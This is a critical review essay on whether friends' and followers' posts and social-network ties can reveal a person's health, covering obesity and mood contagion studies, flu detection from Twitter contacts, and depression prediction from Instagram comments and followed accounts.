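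People in the high-scoring group had followers with higher scores and followed accounts with higher scores. They were also somewhat more likely to follow back a follower with a high score than one with a low score. On most measures, their contacts were no more likely to know each other than anyone else's. Cao and colleagues suggest that people with traumatic childhoods may seek each other out for support.

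Another possible explanation is that some of the measured clustering reflects what people talk about rather than what happened to them. The researchers found one comparison group by searching for tweets that mentioned the user's parents, and the other by searching for words such as "school", "basketball" and "game". Everyone in both groups had low scores, but the followers of those who wrote about their parents scored higher than the followers of the others. Perhaps people who write about their families have friends who do the same, and the classifier partly responds to the topic.

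The same difficulty is worse in Shuai and colleagues' study of three proposed disorders of social media use. In one of them, "cyber-relationship addiction", online relationships become more important to someone than those with friends and family offline. In the first part of the study, which had independent labels, 3,126 recruits filled in questionnaires, and psychiatrists judged 389 of them to be potential cases of at least one disorder. A classifier trained on Facebook activity then reached 83% accuracy.

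Next, the researchers ran their classifier on a separate Facebook dataset of about 63,000 users, whose mental health nobody had assessed. It labelled some users as having cyber-relationship addiction, and gave the same label to about 45% of those users' friends. This apparently very strong homophily is circular as evidence that the disorder clusters, because the classifier labelled both people in every friendship. The figure shows that the classifier tends to treat friends alike, but not whether it is right to do so.

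The classifier could plausibly be wrong about both friends at once. The larger dataset recorded little more than who had acted on whose page and when, and one of the classifier's most important features was the intensity of a user's bursts of activity. A lively exchange between two friends is a burst for both of them, so it could push both towards the same label. Shared mistakes like this create clustering, whereas independent mistakes would tend to hide it. Shuai and colleagues also built a version of their system that made close friends' features more similar, on the assumption that close friends share disorders. They do not mention that step in their account of the larger dataset, so it may not have contributed to the 45%.

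Even with perfect labels, interpreting the 45% would require a base rate. Among the recruits, 246 of 3,126 had cyber-relationship addiction, just under 8%. If the share in the larger dataset were the same, and users had similar numbers of friends, adjusted homophily would be about 0.40, far above the 0.087 in the worked example. If the classifier had labelled 45% of all users as addicted, adjusted homophily would be zero. The researchers called this part of their analysis exploratory because they had no independent labels. To get them, they would have to assess both people in each friendship with something other than online activity, such as questionnaires or medical records.

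## Why do friends resemble each other in health?

Several studies have assessed both friends offline, with physical examinations, questionnaires or medical records, and generally find that friends resemble each other in health. Researchers have argued since 2007 about the cause, and especially about whether conditions such as obesity and depression can spread from one friend to another.

### Three explanations and their predictions

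Friends may resemble each other in health because people choose friends who are like them, because one friend's health affects the other's (contagion), or because friends share an environment. These explanations seem to make different predictions about when friends become alike and whether it matters who considers whom a friend.

| Explanation | When the resemblance appears | Does it matter who named whom as a friend? |
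|---|---|---|
| Choosing similar friends | Before the friendship | Apparently not |
| Contagion | During the friendship, with one friend changing first | Yes, if people copy the friends they name |
| Shared environment | When both are exposed to the same thing | Apparently not |

The timing of a change in health can't always show whether one friend influenced the other. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) gives the example of two students, Pat and Lee, who become friends because both have recently had an injury. The injuries also make them gain weight during the friendship, as contagion would predict, but neither has influenced the other.

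*Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) uses the old question of whether you would jump off a bridge if your friend did. Ian might jump after Joey because he copies Joey, because they became friends through a shared love of thrills, or because the bridge is collapsing under both of them. Restraining Joey would keep Ian from jumping only if Ian copies him, but someone who just watches them jump may be unable to tell which explanation is right.

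### Obesity in Framingham

The best-known evidence for contagion comes from the Framingham Heart Study, which began in a Massachusetts town in 1948. To keep track of participants between examinations, the staff asked them to name a close friend who would know where to find them. Some of these friends were also in the study. Christakis and Fowler (2007), in *The Spread of Obesity in a Large Social Network over 32 Years*, used the handwritten tracking sheets to reconstruct a network of 12,067 people. They had body measurements from seven rounds of examinations between 1971 and 2003, and treated 5,124 of the people in the network as targets.

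Obese people clustered in this network. The contacts of an obese person were about 45% more likely to be obese than if obesity were scattered at random. The excess was about 20% for contacts of contacts and 10% one step further out.

To look for contagion, Christakis and Fowler used logistic regression to predict whether a target was obese at one examination. The main inputs were whether the target and the friend had each been obese at the previous examination, and whether the friend was obese now. They included the friend's earlier status to account for obese people choosing each other as friends, so that the friend's current status would show whether a change in the friend's obesity status went with a change in the target's. They estimated that a target's chance of becoming obese rose by 57% if a friend the target had named became obese.

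The estimate depended on which person had named the other as a friend. Christakis and Fowler reported the first two rows below. The last row is from Lyons (2010), who calculated its approximate interval in *The Spread of Evidence-Poor Medicine via Flawed Social-Network Analysis*.

| Friendship | Increase in the target's risk | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Each named the other | 171% | 59% to 326% |
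| Only the target named the friend | 57% | 6% to 123% |
| Only the friend named the target | 13% | −28% to 68% |

Christakis and Fowler argued that a shared environment could not explain this pattern. A new fast-food restaurant, for example, should cause weight gain in both friends, regardless of which one had named the other as a friend. But people might well imitate a friend they admire more than someone who admires them. Distance also seemed not to matter. Weight gain was as closely associated between friends who lived hundreds of miles apart as between those who lived nearby, while next-door neighbours showed no association. For spouses, who share a home and many meals, the increase was 37%.

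Lyons replied that the estimates are too imprecise to support the argument. The 13% and 57% estimates each lie within the other's confidence interval, so the difference could be due to chance.

Lyons also argued that choice or a shared environment could produce the same ordering. Suppose everyone names the person most like them. The friend a person names is then more like them than someone who names them without being named back. Two people who name each other are each other's closest match, so they tend to be even more alike. Lyons thought the results for friends who lived far apart suggested choice, because people can keep a similar friend after moving away.

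Christakis and Fowler replied in *Social Contagion Theory* that the same ordering had appeared for many behaviours and in more than one dataset, including Add Health, a long-running American study of adolescents. In *Estimating peer effects on health in social networks* (2008), they found that a student's body mass index rose by 0.033 points for each point gained by a friend the student had named, compared with 0.002 points for a friend who had named the student. Each estimate had a standard error of 0.014, so if the two were independent, the gap between them would be about 1.6 standard errors, below the roughly two usually needed for statistical significance. A consistent ordering across datasets is better evidence than any one of these comparisons, but as Lyons pointed out, people's choice of friends could produce it too.

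### Contagious acne, headaches and height

Cohen-Cole and Fletcher (2008), in *Detecting implausible social network effects in acne, height, and headaches*, applied the same kind of regression to traits that should not spread between friends. If the regression showed contagion anyway, its results for obesity would be less convincing. They used data on between 4,300 and 5,400 Add Health students who had named a friend in the study.

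In a study by Cohen-Cole and Fletcher, students had 62% higher odds of acne if a friend had acne, and 47% higher odds of headaches if a friend had headaches. Each extra inch of a friend's height was associated with about a fifth of an inch in the student's height. When Cohen-Cole and Fletcher adjusted for the students' environment, all three associations shrank and were no longer statistically significant.

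Christakis and Fowler objected that the results for acne and headaches had not been significant by the usual standard in the first place. The confidence intervals support this objection, since both include no effect. They also suggested that some of the effects could be real. Friends might share a headache remedy or smoking habits that affect growth. Add Health also asked students their height instead of measuring it, so a student with tall friends might exaggerate their own.

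The height result is harder to dismiss, because its interval of 0.15 to 0.26 is well above zero. If exaggeration explains it, the regression detected the spread of exaggerated reports among students rather than a spread in actual height. The same problem applies to inferring health from posts with a classifier. If friends pick up each other's way of talking about stress, their posts may become more alike even though their health does not.

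Christakis and Fowler cite an analysis by VanderWeele, who estimated how strong unmeasured influences would have to be to account for the published findings on each trait. He concluded that the findings for obesity and quitting smoking were reasonably robust, those for happiness and loneliness were less so, and those for acne, headaches and height could easily be explained by such influences.

### Why watching a network cannot settle the question

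Shalizi and Thomas showed more generally that if people choose friends partly based on a trait that isn't recorded, and that trait also affects health, researchers cannot use data on friendships and health to separate choice from contagion without further assumptions.

Suppose some students have a hidden vulnerability to low mood, and vulnerable students tend to befriend each other. Nobody's mood affects anyone else's. The argument then has three steps:

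1. If Joey had low mood last term, he is more likely to be vulnerable.
2. If Joey is vulnerable, his friend Ian is more likely to be vulnerable too.
3. If Ian is vulnerable, he is more likely to have low mood this term.

Joey's mood last term therefore predicts Ian's mood this term, just as it would if low mood were contagious.

Taking account of Ian's own past mood, as Christakis and Fowler did with their targets' past obesity, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose half of all students are vulnerable, and in 80% of friendships, both students are vulnerable or neither is. In any term, a vulnerable student has a 50% chance of low mood and any other student has a 10% chance. The table includes only targets who were well last term.

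| The friend's mood last term | Chance that the target is vulnerable | Chance that the target has low mood this term |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 56% | 33% |
| Well | 28% | 21% |

These target students all have the same recent history, but those with a friend in low mood are still about 50% more likely to develop low mood themselves. A vulnerable student can have one good term, so the friend's history still adds information. A regression would attribute the difference to the friend's influence.

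Shalizi and Thomas also tested the argument from the direction of friendship. They simulated 400 people who had no influence on each other. Each person had a hidden trait, tended to know people with a similar trait, and named one friend, preferably someone near the middle of the trait's range. In about 77% of 5,000 runs, the regression showed the difference between named friends and namers that researchers would expect from contagion. A difference between the two directions can therefore arise without contagion. But the simulation doesn't reproduce the Framingham results, because the apparent effect of a named friend was negative in 4,010 of the runs and positive in Framingham.

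Christakis and Fowler accept that this can happen but doubt that it often does. It requires the people named as friends to differ systematically from those who name them, and the hidden trait to affect health differently at different levels of the trait. They also cite simulations by Iwashyna and colleagues, in which people chose friends based on a hidden trait and the regression still detected influence reliably. This part of the dispute is therefore about how large the bias is in real networks, which neither side could measure with the Framingham data.

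A researcher could avoid the problem by recording every trait that affects who befriends whom, or every trait that affects both friendship and health. Shalizi and Thomas call a complete record of this kind "Utopian". A more practical approach is to find contacts, or changes in contacts' behaviour, that the target did not choose.

### Changing what people see

In an experiment, the researcher decides who is exposed to what. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reports an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users. The researchers hid some of friends' positive posts from one group's news feeds and some of friends' negative posts from another's. Because they assigned users at random, neither the choice of friends nor a shared environment could explain a difference between the groups.

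Users who saw fewer positive posts wrote slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones. Seeing fewer negative posts had the opposite effect. The largest change was about 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand. A change that small is detectable only in a huge sample and would be useless for inferring one person's mood. The experiment measured word use over a short period, not mood or illness. The journal later added an *Editorial Expression of Concern* because of questions about whether users had given informed consent and could opt out.

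Coviello, Sohn and colleagues (2014), in *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks*, used rain to test whether emotions spread between friends. Rain changed the emotional content of Facebook users' posts, and also that of their friends' posts in cities where it wasn't raining. People don't choose their friends based on when it will rain, so this is good evidence that emotional expression spreads. For each person the rain affected directly, about one or two others changed what they wrote. That total covers all of a user's friends, so the effect on any one of them could still be tiny.

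### Moods among American students

Researchers can't ethically make someone depressed to test whether depression spreads to their friends, so studies of illness have to rely on observation. *Spreading of components of mood in adolescent social networks* (Eyre, House and colleagues, 2017) used data from 2,194 Add Health students who answered 18 questions about depressive symptoms twice, 6 to 12 months apart. The researchers counted how many of each student's friends were in a worse mood than the student at the first survey. They compared statistical models in which this number affected the student's later mood with models in which it did not.

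The more friends a student had in a worse mood, the more likely the student's own mood was to worsen. In the fitted model, the chance rises from about 39% for a student with no such friends to about 58% for a student with five. Friends in a better mood had the opposite effect. Eyre and colleagues concluded that both good and bad moods spread, but that bad moods were not contagious enough to push students over the threshold for depression.

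At least part of this has a simpler explanation. A student in an unusually good mood will have more friends whose mood is worse than their own, and will probably feel worse at the next survey because unusual moods tend not to last. The model's probabilities depended on the number of such friends but not on the student's own starting score, so this drift back towards normal could look like contagion even if friends had no influence.

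### Diagnoses among Finnish classmates

School classes offer a better comparison because pupils don't choose their classmates. In Finland, a child's school depends mainly on where the family lives. Alho, Gutvilig and colleagues (2024), in *Transmission of Mental Disorders in Adolescent Peer Networks*, linked Finnish school and medical registers for 713,809 people born between 1985 and 1997. They followed the 666,376 who had no diagnosed mental disorder by the end of ninth grade, at about age 16, for a median of 11 years. About a quarter later received a diagnosis.

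Pupils with one diagnosed classmate were hardly more likely to receive a diagnosis than pupils with none. For those with more than one, the rate was 5% higher. In the first year, the rate was 9% higher for pupils with one diagnosed classmate and 18% higher for those with more than one.

Part of the association came from the schools and their surroundings. Before the researchers adjusted for these, pupils who had a classmate with a mood disorder were 32% more likely to be diagnosed with one in the first year. The full set of adjustments, which also covered the parents' education, income and mental health, lowered this to 21%. Anything that affected one class but not the rest of the school, such as a bullying teacher, could still account for some of the remainder. In The Hospitalist, Alho described the associations as "not necessarily causal".

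Even if classmates do affect each other, the illness itself may not spread between them. According to Psychiatric News (2024), Alho and colleagues suggest that having a diagnosed classmate can make mental disorders seem more normal. A pupil who was already depressed might then recognise the symptoms and see a doctor. Diagnoses would rise even though nobody had become more ill.

In *Risk of Mental Disorders in Adolescence Associated with Peers' Diagnoses and Genetic Predispositions* (2026), the team followed 604,819 people from age 17 and compared schoolmates with people of the same age who lived nearby. If local conditions explained the clustering, it should also appear among neighbours. Students whose upper secondary schoolmates had the most mood disorder diagnoses were 21% more likely to receive one later than students whose schoolmates had the fewest. Among people in the same postcode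 area, the difference was only 2%.

But Finnish students apply to upper secondary schools, so similar students may choose the same ones. The researchers allowed for the difference between academic and vocational schools, but not for every reason a student might prefer one school over another. In lower secondary schools, where students have much less choice, the figure was 6%, compared with 21% in upper secondary schools. Alho and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because older adolescents are more open to influence from their peers, and because follow-up of this group began while most were still at the upper secondary school. School choice could still explain much of the gap.

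When the researchers counted only schoolmates' diagnoses from after age 15, the associations became weaker. This supports the idea that diagnoses spread because people become more willing to seek help, since recent illness should matter most if symptoms passed directly between students. However, leaving out earlier diagnoses also leaves out years of contact with ill schoolmates, which could weaken the associations too.

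The researchers also estimated schoolmates' genetic risk from their relatives' diagnoses. For substance use disorders, upper secondary students whose schoolmates had the highest genetic risk were 41% more likely to receive a diagnosis than those whose schoolmates had the lowest. The results were similar when the researchers used only schoolmates with no diagnosis. A student's drinking can't change a schoolmate's genes, so students influencing their schoolmates doesn't explain the link. But many drinking problems go undiagnosed, so the schoolmates with high genetic risk may have included heavy drinkers who had never seen a doctor about it.

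### What the cause means for a classifier

Friends' health can help predict a person's health, whatever the reason friends resemble each other. Christakis and Fowler point out that, in the clusters they found, knowing that a person's friend's friend's friend has some trait allows a better-than-chance guess about whether that person has it, even if the trait hasn't spread. Lyons, who rejects their case for contagion, agrees that the clusters exist in the Framingham data, though he attributes their reach partly to unrecorded friendships.

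The reason friends resemble each other affects how quickly information about them goes out of date. If they share a lasting trait, old posts may remain useful for years. *Social Media Posts from Friends during Late Adolescence as Predictors of Young Adult Physical Health* found that people whose friends had made more posts expressing connection slept better and had a lower body mass index at age 28, even after accounting for serious illness before age 18. Inferring a passing mood requires much more recent data, as does inferring an infection, which may be over within days.

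*Emotional Contagion in the Online Depression Community* (Tang, Yu and Yao, 2021) studied 1,548 users of a long comment thread on Weibo where people with depression talk to each other. The emotions in users' posts matched those in the replies they received the same week, but the previous week's replies had no significant effect. Tang and colleagues interpret this as fast contagion. People also write sad replies to sad posts, so the posts may be influencing the replies instead. In either case, a classifier that used last month's replies to estimate this week's mood would probably do badly.

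The cause of the resemblance also affects whether a classifier will work on another platform. A classifier that relies on people choosing similar contacts needs a platform where they can choose freely. On Twitter, someone with depression can follow dozens of strangers who write about it, but they have much less choice about whom to add on a network for colleagues. A classifier that relies on a shared environment needs contacts who live, study or work near the target. If it relies on contagion through posts, the target has to see those posts, which depends on how the platform ranks its feed.

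Whether friends influence each other or choose friends like themselves matters most to anyone who wants to help the target by changing something about the contacts. *A Generative Multi-Agent Framework for Modeling Depressive Language Entrainment* (Hoynck van Papendrecht, Bollen and Roy, 2026) simulated a social network of 200 AI agents that read and responded to each other's messages. Average depression scores, which a language model inferred from the messages, ranged from 5.0 to 7.8 when agents had nine contacts on average, and from 1.5 to 4.0 when they had six. But the researchers had built influence into the simulation. If real people resemble their friends because they chose similar ones, losing a third of those friends would not make them less depressed, and might leave them lonelier.

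Treating the contacts would help the target only if the contacts' illness was affecting the target. If a shared environment was harming them all, the remedy would be to change the school or workplace. If the Finnish researchers are right that diagnosed classmates encourage others to seek help, separating a student from them could do harm, because the student would be just as ill but less likely to see a doctor.

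## Can contacts' posts show that someone has the flu?

Flu should suit a neighbour-based classifier, because it spreads between people who meet and a doctor can confirm who has it. Most early research on flu and Twitter compared tweets with national or regional infection rates. A program can track those rates without knowing which individuals are ill, and may confuse people who have flu with people worried about it. Bodnar and colleagues wanted to identify individual cases, so they began with medical records.

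### The Penn State study

The health service at Pennsylvania State University gave researchers details of 104 people whom medical professionals had diagnosed with influenza in the 2012–13 season. The researchers also had a comparison group of 122 people without a diagnosis. For privacy reasons, they knew only the month of each diagnosis. They had Twitter names for 119 of the 226 people, and 104 of those accounts were usable. Only 35 people had tweeted in the month they were ill.

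The researchers collected 37,599 tweets from the usable accounts and about 31 million from 913,082 friends and followers, whose consent the paper does not mention. They looked for signs of illness in five ways:

- They searched the target's tweets for seven words they had picked themselves, such as "flu", "sick" and "fever".
- They ranked the 12,393 most common words by how well each one predicted influenza, and used the top 10, 100 or 1,000.
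- They read tweets by hand. Of the 1,609 tweets from ill months, 58 were about the writer being ill, and these came from 17 of the 35 patients. In an equal number of tweets from healthy months, nobody wrote about having influenza.
- They looked for months in which someone tweeted unusually often or unusually rarely. This caught 14 of 39 ill months and wrongly flagged 27 of 219 healthy ones. The paper does not explain why there are 39 ill months here but only 35 people who tweeted while ill.
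- They ran the keyword searches on the pooled tweets of the target's contacts.

For the last of these, Bodnar and colleagues divided each word count by the total number of characters the contacts had written. Most of the classifiers they tried detected some signal in both friends' and followers' tweets, but followers' tweets worked better. They suggest this is because people often follow celebrities and news organisations, which rarely follow them back, so a follower is more likely to be someone the target knows.

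The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for the difference is weaker than it looks. The researchers re-ran each classifier 100 times with different divisions of the data and analysed more than 109,000 AUC scores as if they were independent observations. With that many scores, almost any difference is statistically significant, even though the scores all come from the same few patients. The choice between followers and friends accounted for about 1% of the variation in the scores. If the runs were evenly divided between the two, the average gap in AUC was about 0.06.

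Some patients had not tweeted at all in the month they were ill, and the researchers kept their accounts in the control group. These patients resemble the student who goes quiet while sick, for whom contacts' posts would be the only evidence. If a program had correctly inferred their illness from their followers, the test would presumably have counted this as a mistake.

### Testing the 99.53% accuracy

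Finally, the researchers took the best classifier of each of the five kinds and fed their outputs into another classifier. The most accurate of the five versions they tried used AdaBoost, which trains a series of simple classifiers, each giving more weight to the cases that earlier ones got wrong. This version was right 99.53% of the time. Bodnar and colleagues concluded that they could diagnose a person this accurately "even if she does not discuss her health".

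Most people are healthy in most months, so high accuracy is easy to reach. In the test of tweeting rates, 219 of the 258 months were healthy, so a program that called every month healthy would have been right 85% of the time.

For the combined classifier, the figure to beat was probably higher. The paper does not give its number of test cases, but the accuracies of all five versions match whole numbers of correct answers out of 644, with 641 for AdaBoost. There were only about 100 people, so each case was probably one person in one month. This is an inference from the percentages, but if it is right, and 35 to 39 of those months were ill ones, the comparison looks like this:

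| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best single classifier (words ranked by computer) | 89.72% |
| Calling every month healthy | about 94% (estimate) |
| Reading the target's tweets by hand | about 97% (estimate) |
| Combined classifier (AdaBoost) | 99.53% |

The estimate for reading by hand assumes that the human readers would have raised no false alarms in any healthy month, as in their sample. They would then have been wrong only about the patients who never mentioned being ill. So one of the five inputs, which involves no contacts or automation, could account for much of the final accuracy.

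A program would have classified the tweets less accurately than human readers did. In *OMG U got flu?*, Collier, Son and Nguyen (2011) trained standard classifiers to recognise tweets in which people reported having influenza. The best type of classifier reached an F1 of 0.61 to 0.70, depending on the features it used. The classifiers had difficulty with slang, misspellings, questions, hypothetical remarks and mentions of illnesses from the distant past. Bodnar and colleagues acknowledge that reading tweets by hand does not scale, and they describe it as an upper limit on how well a program could classify them.

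The hand-read tweets can't explain the whole result. AdaBoost made three mistakes in 644 cases, so on these assumptions it must have identified at least 15 of the 18 patients who did not mention their illness. The paper gives no separate result for those patients, and several aspects of the test could have made them too easy to find.

The choice of words could have leaked information from the test cases. The researchers ranked thousands of words by how well they predicted influenza, and the paper does not say that they left the test cases out of this ranking. With so many words and so few patients, some words will match the ill months by chance. The paper's list of the thirty most predictive word stems includes "flu" and "sick", but also "salt", "riot" and "oblig". Ten of the thirty were about 26.8 times as common in ill months as in healthy ones, which probably means that each appeared only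 a handful of times. The paper also does not say whether the five inputs for each test case came from classifiers trained without that case.

If each case was one month of one person's data, information may also have leaked from the training data into the test. The researchers tested the combination by leaving out one case at a time, so the training data would have included the same person's other months. The program could then have learned to recognise people who were always healthy, although this would not have helped it find the one month in which someone was ill.

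The time of year is a further problem for the contacts' tweets in particular. Influenza diagnoses cluster in the flu season, when everyone's followers write more about being ill. A program that only detected the season from followers' tweets would pick out ill months better than chance, without learning anything about the target. Comparing ill and healthy people within the same month could have ruled this out, but the paper describes no such comparison.

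Bodnar and colleagues did not report how well the combination did without the contacts' tweets, so the paper doesn't show whether those tweets improved it. The best single classifier, which used the target's own words, had an AUC of 0.85, so the contacts' tweets alone scored no higher than that. The study is reasonable evidence that followers' tweets contain some information about who has influenza, but the 99.53% does not measure how much.

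### Sick friends and encounters in New York

Sadilek, Kautz and Silenzio (2012), in *Predicting Disease Transmission from Geo-Tagged Micro-Blog Data*, relied much more on other people's data. They collected almost 16 million public tweets from the New York area over a month beginning on 18 May 2010, and concentrated on 6,237 users who had each posted more than 100 GPS-tagged tweets. They counted two users as friends only if each followed the other, which excludes most celebrities.

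A text classifier picked out tweets whose writers seemed to have an infectious illness. The researchers treated each writer as ill for up to four days after the tweet. They recorded an encounter whenever two users appeared in the same 100-metre square within 12 hours of each other.

A conditional random field predicted the target's health. This type of model estimates a whole sequence of daily states (healthy or ill) together, so the estimate for one day affects the next. For each day, its inputs were the day of the week and the numbers of encounters with sick users, different sick users encountered, and sick friends, counted separately for that day and each of the seven days before it. None of these inputs came from what the target had written, although detecting encounters required the target's location.

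The best version had a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.18. For every 100 days on which targets were ill, it correctly flagged about 18, missed the other 82, and wrongly flagged about one healthy day. Sadilek and colleagues comment that about 80% of infections left no trace in their data. Some users became ill after a long time in which all their friends were healthy and they had met nobody who was sick. These results come from using friends and encounters together. With only one of the two, predictions several days ahead became erratic.

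A companion paper, *Modeling Spread of Disease from Social Interactions*, gives a better idea of what friends contribute. The researchers found that a healthy user's chance of being ill the next day rose with the number of sick friends, n, roughly as

chance = 0.003 × e^(0.413n)

Each additional sick friend multiplies a person's chance of falling ill the next day by about 1.5. The chance is 0.3% with no sick friends, 2.4% with five and 19% with ten. Someone with five sick friends is therefore eight times as likely to fall ill as someone with none, but will still almost certainly be well. The total number of friends made no difference.

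The chance of illness also rose with the number of encounters with sick people. The paper gives a 20% chance after 40 encounters, although the researchers' fitted curve gives about 12%. When they counted only sick friends whom the target had not encountered, the chance was almost as high for up to about six friends. They think a Twitter link is a proxy for shared meals, classes and journeys that the GPS data did not record, rather than a means of spreading infection.

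These results depend on what people tweeted, because Sadilek and colleagues had no medical records. Someone who was ill but didn't tweet about it counted as healthy, so the study could not test whether friends' posts reveal an illness that the target doesn't mention. The model predicted only whether a target would soon tweet about being ill. That could depend on friends' tweeting habits as well as on infection, since people whose friends complain about colds may be more willing to complain about their own.

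The researchers report a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.97 for the text classifier that supplied these labels, far better than Collier and colleagues achieved. But the test used 700,000 tweets, and people had labelled only 5,128, so other programs must have supplied nearly all of the labels. The researchers had also kept only tweets that were easy for those programs to classify. The classifier's estimates had a correlation of 0.73 with Google's estimates of flu in New York, but the comparison covered only six days, so its accuracy over weeks or seasons is equally uncertain.

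Friendship may also be a poor guide to who meets whom. *Limits of Friendship Networks in Predicting Epidemic Risk* (Coviello, Franceschetti and colleagues, 2015) used data from the review site Yelp, where users can list their friends, and counted two users as having met if both reviewed the same business on the same day. Of the 72,786 users with at least one listed friend and one such meeting, only 9,527 had met a listed friend.

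The researchers then simulated one infection spreading through the meetings and another spreading through the friendships, both starting from the same person. The two epidemics grew similarly but infected very different people. People closer to the first case in the friendship network had a higher risk, but the friendships were bad at identifying who would be infected. The study probably exaggerates this problem, because friends who eat together rarely both write a review that day. When the researchers periodically corrected the simulation with information about who was really infected, its predictions became satisfactory.

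### Friends as early sensors of an outbreak

Friends can be more useful for detecting an epidemic than for diagnosing an individual. In *Social Network Sensors for Early Detection of Contagious Outbreaks*, Christakis and Fowler (2010) followed 744 Harvard students during the autumn 2009 flu outbreak. They chose 319 students at random, and those students named the other 425 as friends.

They expected the friends to catch influenza earlier because of the friendship paradox, the fact that people's friends have, on average, more friends than they do. Popular people appear on many lists of friends, so naming a friend tends to pick them out. If people have μ friends on average, with a variance of σ², then the average number of friends that a friend has is

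μ + σ²/μ

For instance, if people have 10 friends on average, with a variance of 50, their friends have 15 friends on average. People with more contacts have more chances to be infected early.

The outbreak ran 13.9 days earlier among the friends than in the random group according to medical staff's diagnoses, and 3.2 days earlier according to the students' own reports of symptoms. With the diagnoses, a significant difference appeared on day 16, which was 46 days before the peak.

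The lead is a difference between groups, so we can infer very little from it about any one student. The proportions infected in the two groups diverged and then converged, so the friends mainly caught influenza sooner, not more often. Christakis and Fowler also stress that the friendships do not show how the infection reached anyone. They did not test whether illness among the friends a student named predicted that student's own illness, and they used no social media posts.

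The size of the lead depends on the network. In simulations in *Forecasting the Flu* (Shao, Hossain and colleagues, 2016), the method gave an average warning of 11 days in one network and none in another. The first network was a map of internet routers from Oregon, in which the average router had about four links and the busiest had 2,312. The second was a realistic model of two million people in Miami, who had 50 contacts on average and 425 at most. The friendship paradox is much weaker when numbers of contacts vary less, so the Harvard lead might not appear in a city.

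The method also works for things other than disease. Garcia-Herranz, Moro and colleagues (2014), in *Using Friends as Sensors to Detect Global-Scale Contagious Outbreaks*, found that accounts followed by randomly chosen Twitter users adopted popular hashtags about seven days before those users did. Unlike influenza, however, hashtags spread through Twitter itself.

In *Social media sensors as early signals of influenza outbreaks at scale*, Martín-Corral, García-Herranz and colleagues (2024) identified 19,696 Twitter users in Spain who had written about having flu-like symptoms between December 2012 and April 2015. Those who followed more than 1,000 accounts posted about their symptoms 1.4 weeks earlier on average than the others, although the difference was not statistically significant in one of the three seasons. The researchers used only the number of accounts each user followed, not the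 links between users. Their method could help a health ministry anticipate a flu season, but it does not infer one person's health from another's posts.

### Research since the Penn State study

Researchers could have repeated the work of Bodnar and colleagues during the COVID-19 pandemic, when far more test results were available, but studies of posts again concentrated on populations. *Using Reports of Own and Others' Symptoms and Diagnosis on Social Media* (2020) identified about 492,000 posts from mainland China that reported the writer's or someone else's symptoms or diagnosis, and used them to predict the number of cases rather than to work out who was ill.

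*CRISP* (2020) describes a model that estimates each person's risk of COVID-19 from better evidence than posts, namely test results and records of who was in contact with whom. The model treats infections as unobserved and infers them, along with the probability that each contact passed on the virus. It resembles the New York model but uses test results instead of tweets about feeling ill.

None of these later studies compared contacts' posts with an individual's medical records, so the claim that followers' tweets can reveal a diagnosed case of influenza still seems to rest on the 35 patients at Penn State.

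## Can contacts' posts reveal depression or anxiety?

An episode of depression usually lasts much longer than influenza, so a program has more time to gather evidence. But no laboratory test can confirm who is depressed, so researchers either give people a questionnaire or look for users who have announced a diagnosis. Their studies include from 69 to about 2,200 ill people, compared with 35 in the Penn State influenza study. Few of these studies use what contacts write on their own pages. Most use comments addressed to the target, or just a list of the target's contacts.

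### Comments under Instagram posts

Ricard and colleagues say their 2018 study was the first to show that other people's comments can help identify mental illness. They recruited people through Clickworker, a marketplace for small online tasks, and paid them to share their Instagram profiles and fill in the PHQ-8. This questionnaire asks how often someone has had each of eight symptoms of depression in the past two weeks, and gives a score from 0 to 24. The usual cut-off for depression is 10, but the researchers used 15 to avoid false positives. Of the 2,040 people in the original group, 749 had at least 25 posts, wrote mostly in English and had complete data.

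The program looked up each word and emoji in published lists that rate them by how happy, excited or in control they make people feel. It then calculated the average ratings over a person's 20 most recent posts and how much the ratings varied. A regression used these numbers to predict the questionnaire score.

| Data used | AUC | P value |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own captions | 0.63 | 0.11 |
| Comments | 0.71 | 0.03 |
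| Both | 0.73 | 0.02 |

The comments seem to reveal more than the captions, but the test set contained only 78 people, of whom 8 were depressed. Each depressed person appears in 70 of the 560 pairs that determine the AUC, so a change in one person's ranking could move the AUC by up to 0.125, more than the 0.08 gap between comments and captions. The P values compare each model with chance and match one-sided tests, which count only results better than chance. A two-sided test would give a borderline value of about 0.05 for the comments.

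Ricard and colleagues chose to use 20 posts, which also favoured comments in the comparison. Captions did better when the program used fewer recent posts, and comments did better when it used more. The researchers suggest that people's own moods vary from post to post, while their friends provide a steadier signal. Some of the comments were also the users' own replies, which the researchers couldn't remove because they had stripped out the names.

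At its best cut-off, the comments model correctly identified 57% of people with depression and 87% of people without it. Ricard and colleagues compare this with doctors who don't use a questionnaire, who on average correctly identify 50% and 81%, but they warn that the populations and methods differ. In a group like the test set, where about one in ten people is depressed, only about a third of the people the model flags would have depression.

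### The accounts people follow

Comments are an unreliable source because many posts don't get any. On average, 48% of a person's posts in the Instagram sample had no comments. Lists of followed accounts avoid this problem, and *Predicting Mental Health from Followed Accounts on Twitter* tested them unusually carefully. The researchers publicly registered their choice of models before testing them on the 223 people they had held out.

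The 661 users followed 301,272 different accounts, but only 3,239 of these had at least five followers in the training data. The researchers used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, each built from a different subset of the people and accounts.

In the held-out group, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.24 for depression, 0.23 for anger, 0.20 for anxiety and 0.19 for post-traumatic stress. Even the correlation for depression is weak. If both sets of scores followed a bell curve, 58% of the people in the top half of predicted depression scores would also be in the top half of actual scores, compared with 50% by chance. The program's AUC for identifying the most depressed tenth of users would be about 0.63. The researchers consider their models too inaccurate to diagnose individuals.

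The most informative accounts mostly belonged to celebrities, sports figures and news outlets. The researchers had expected depressed people to follow other depressed people, or perhaps support groups, but few of these accounts had an obvious connection to depression. One that did belonged to the rapper Lil Peep, who had spoken openly about having it. So the result is not good evidence of homophily, and the program may have been detecting something else related to both taste and mood.

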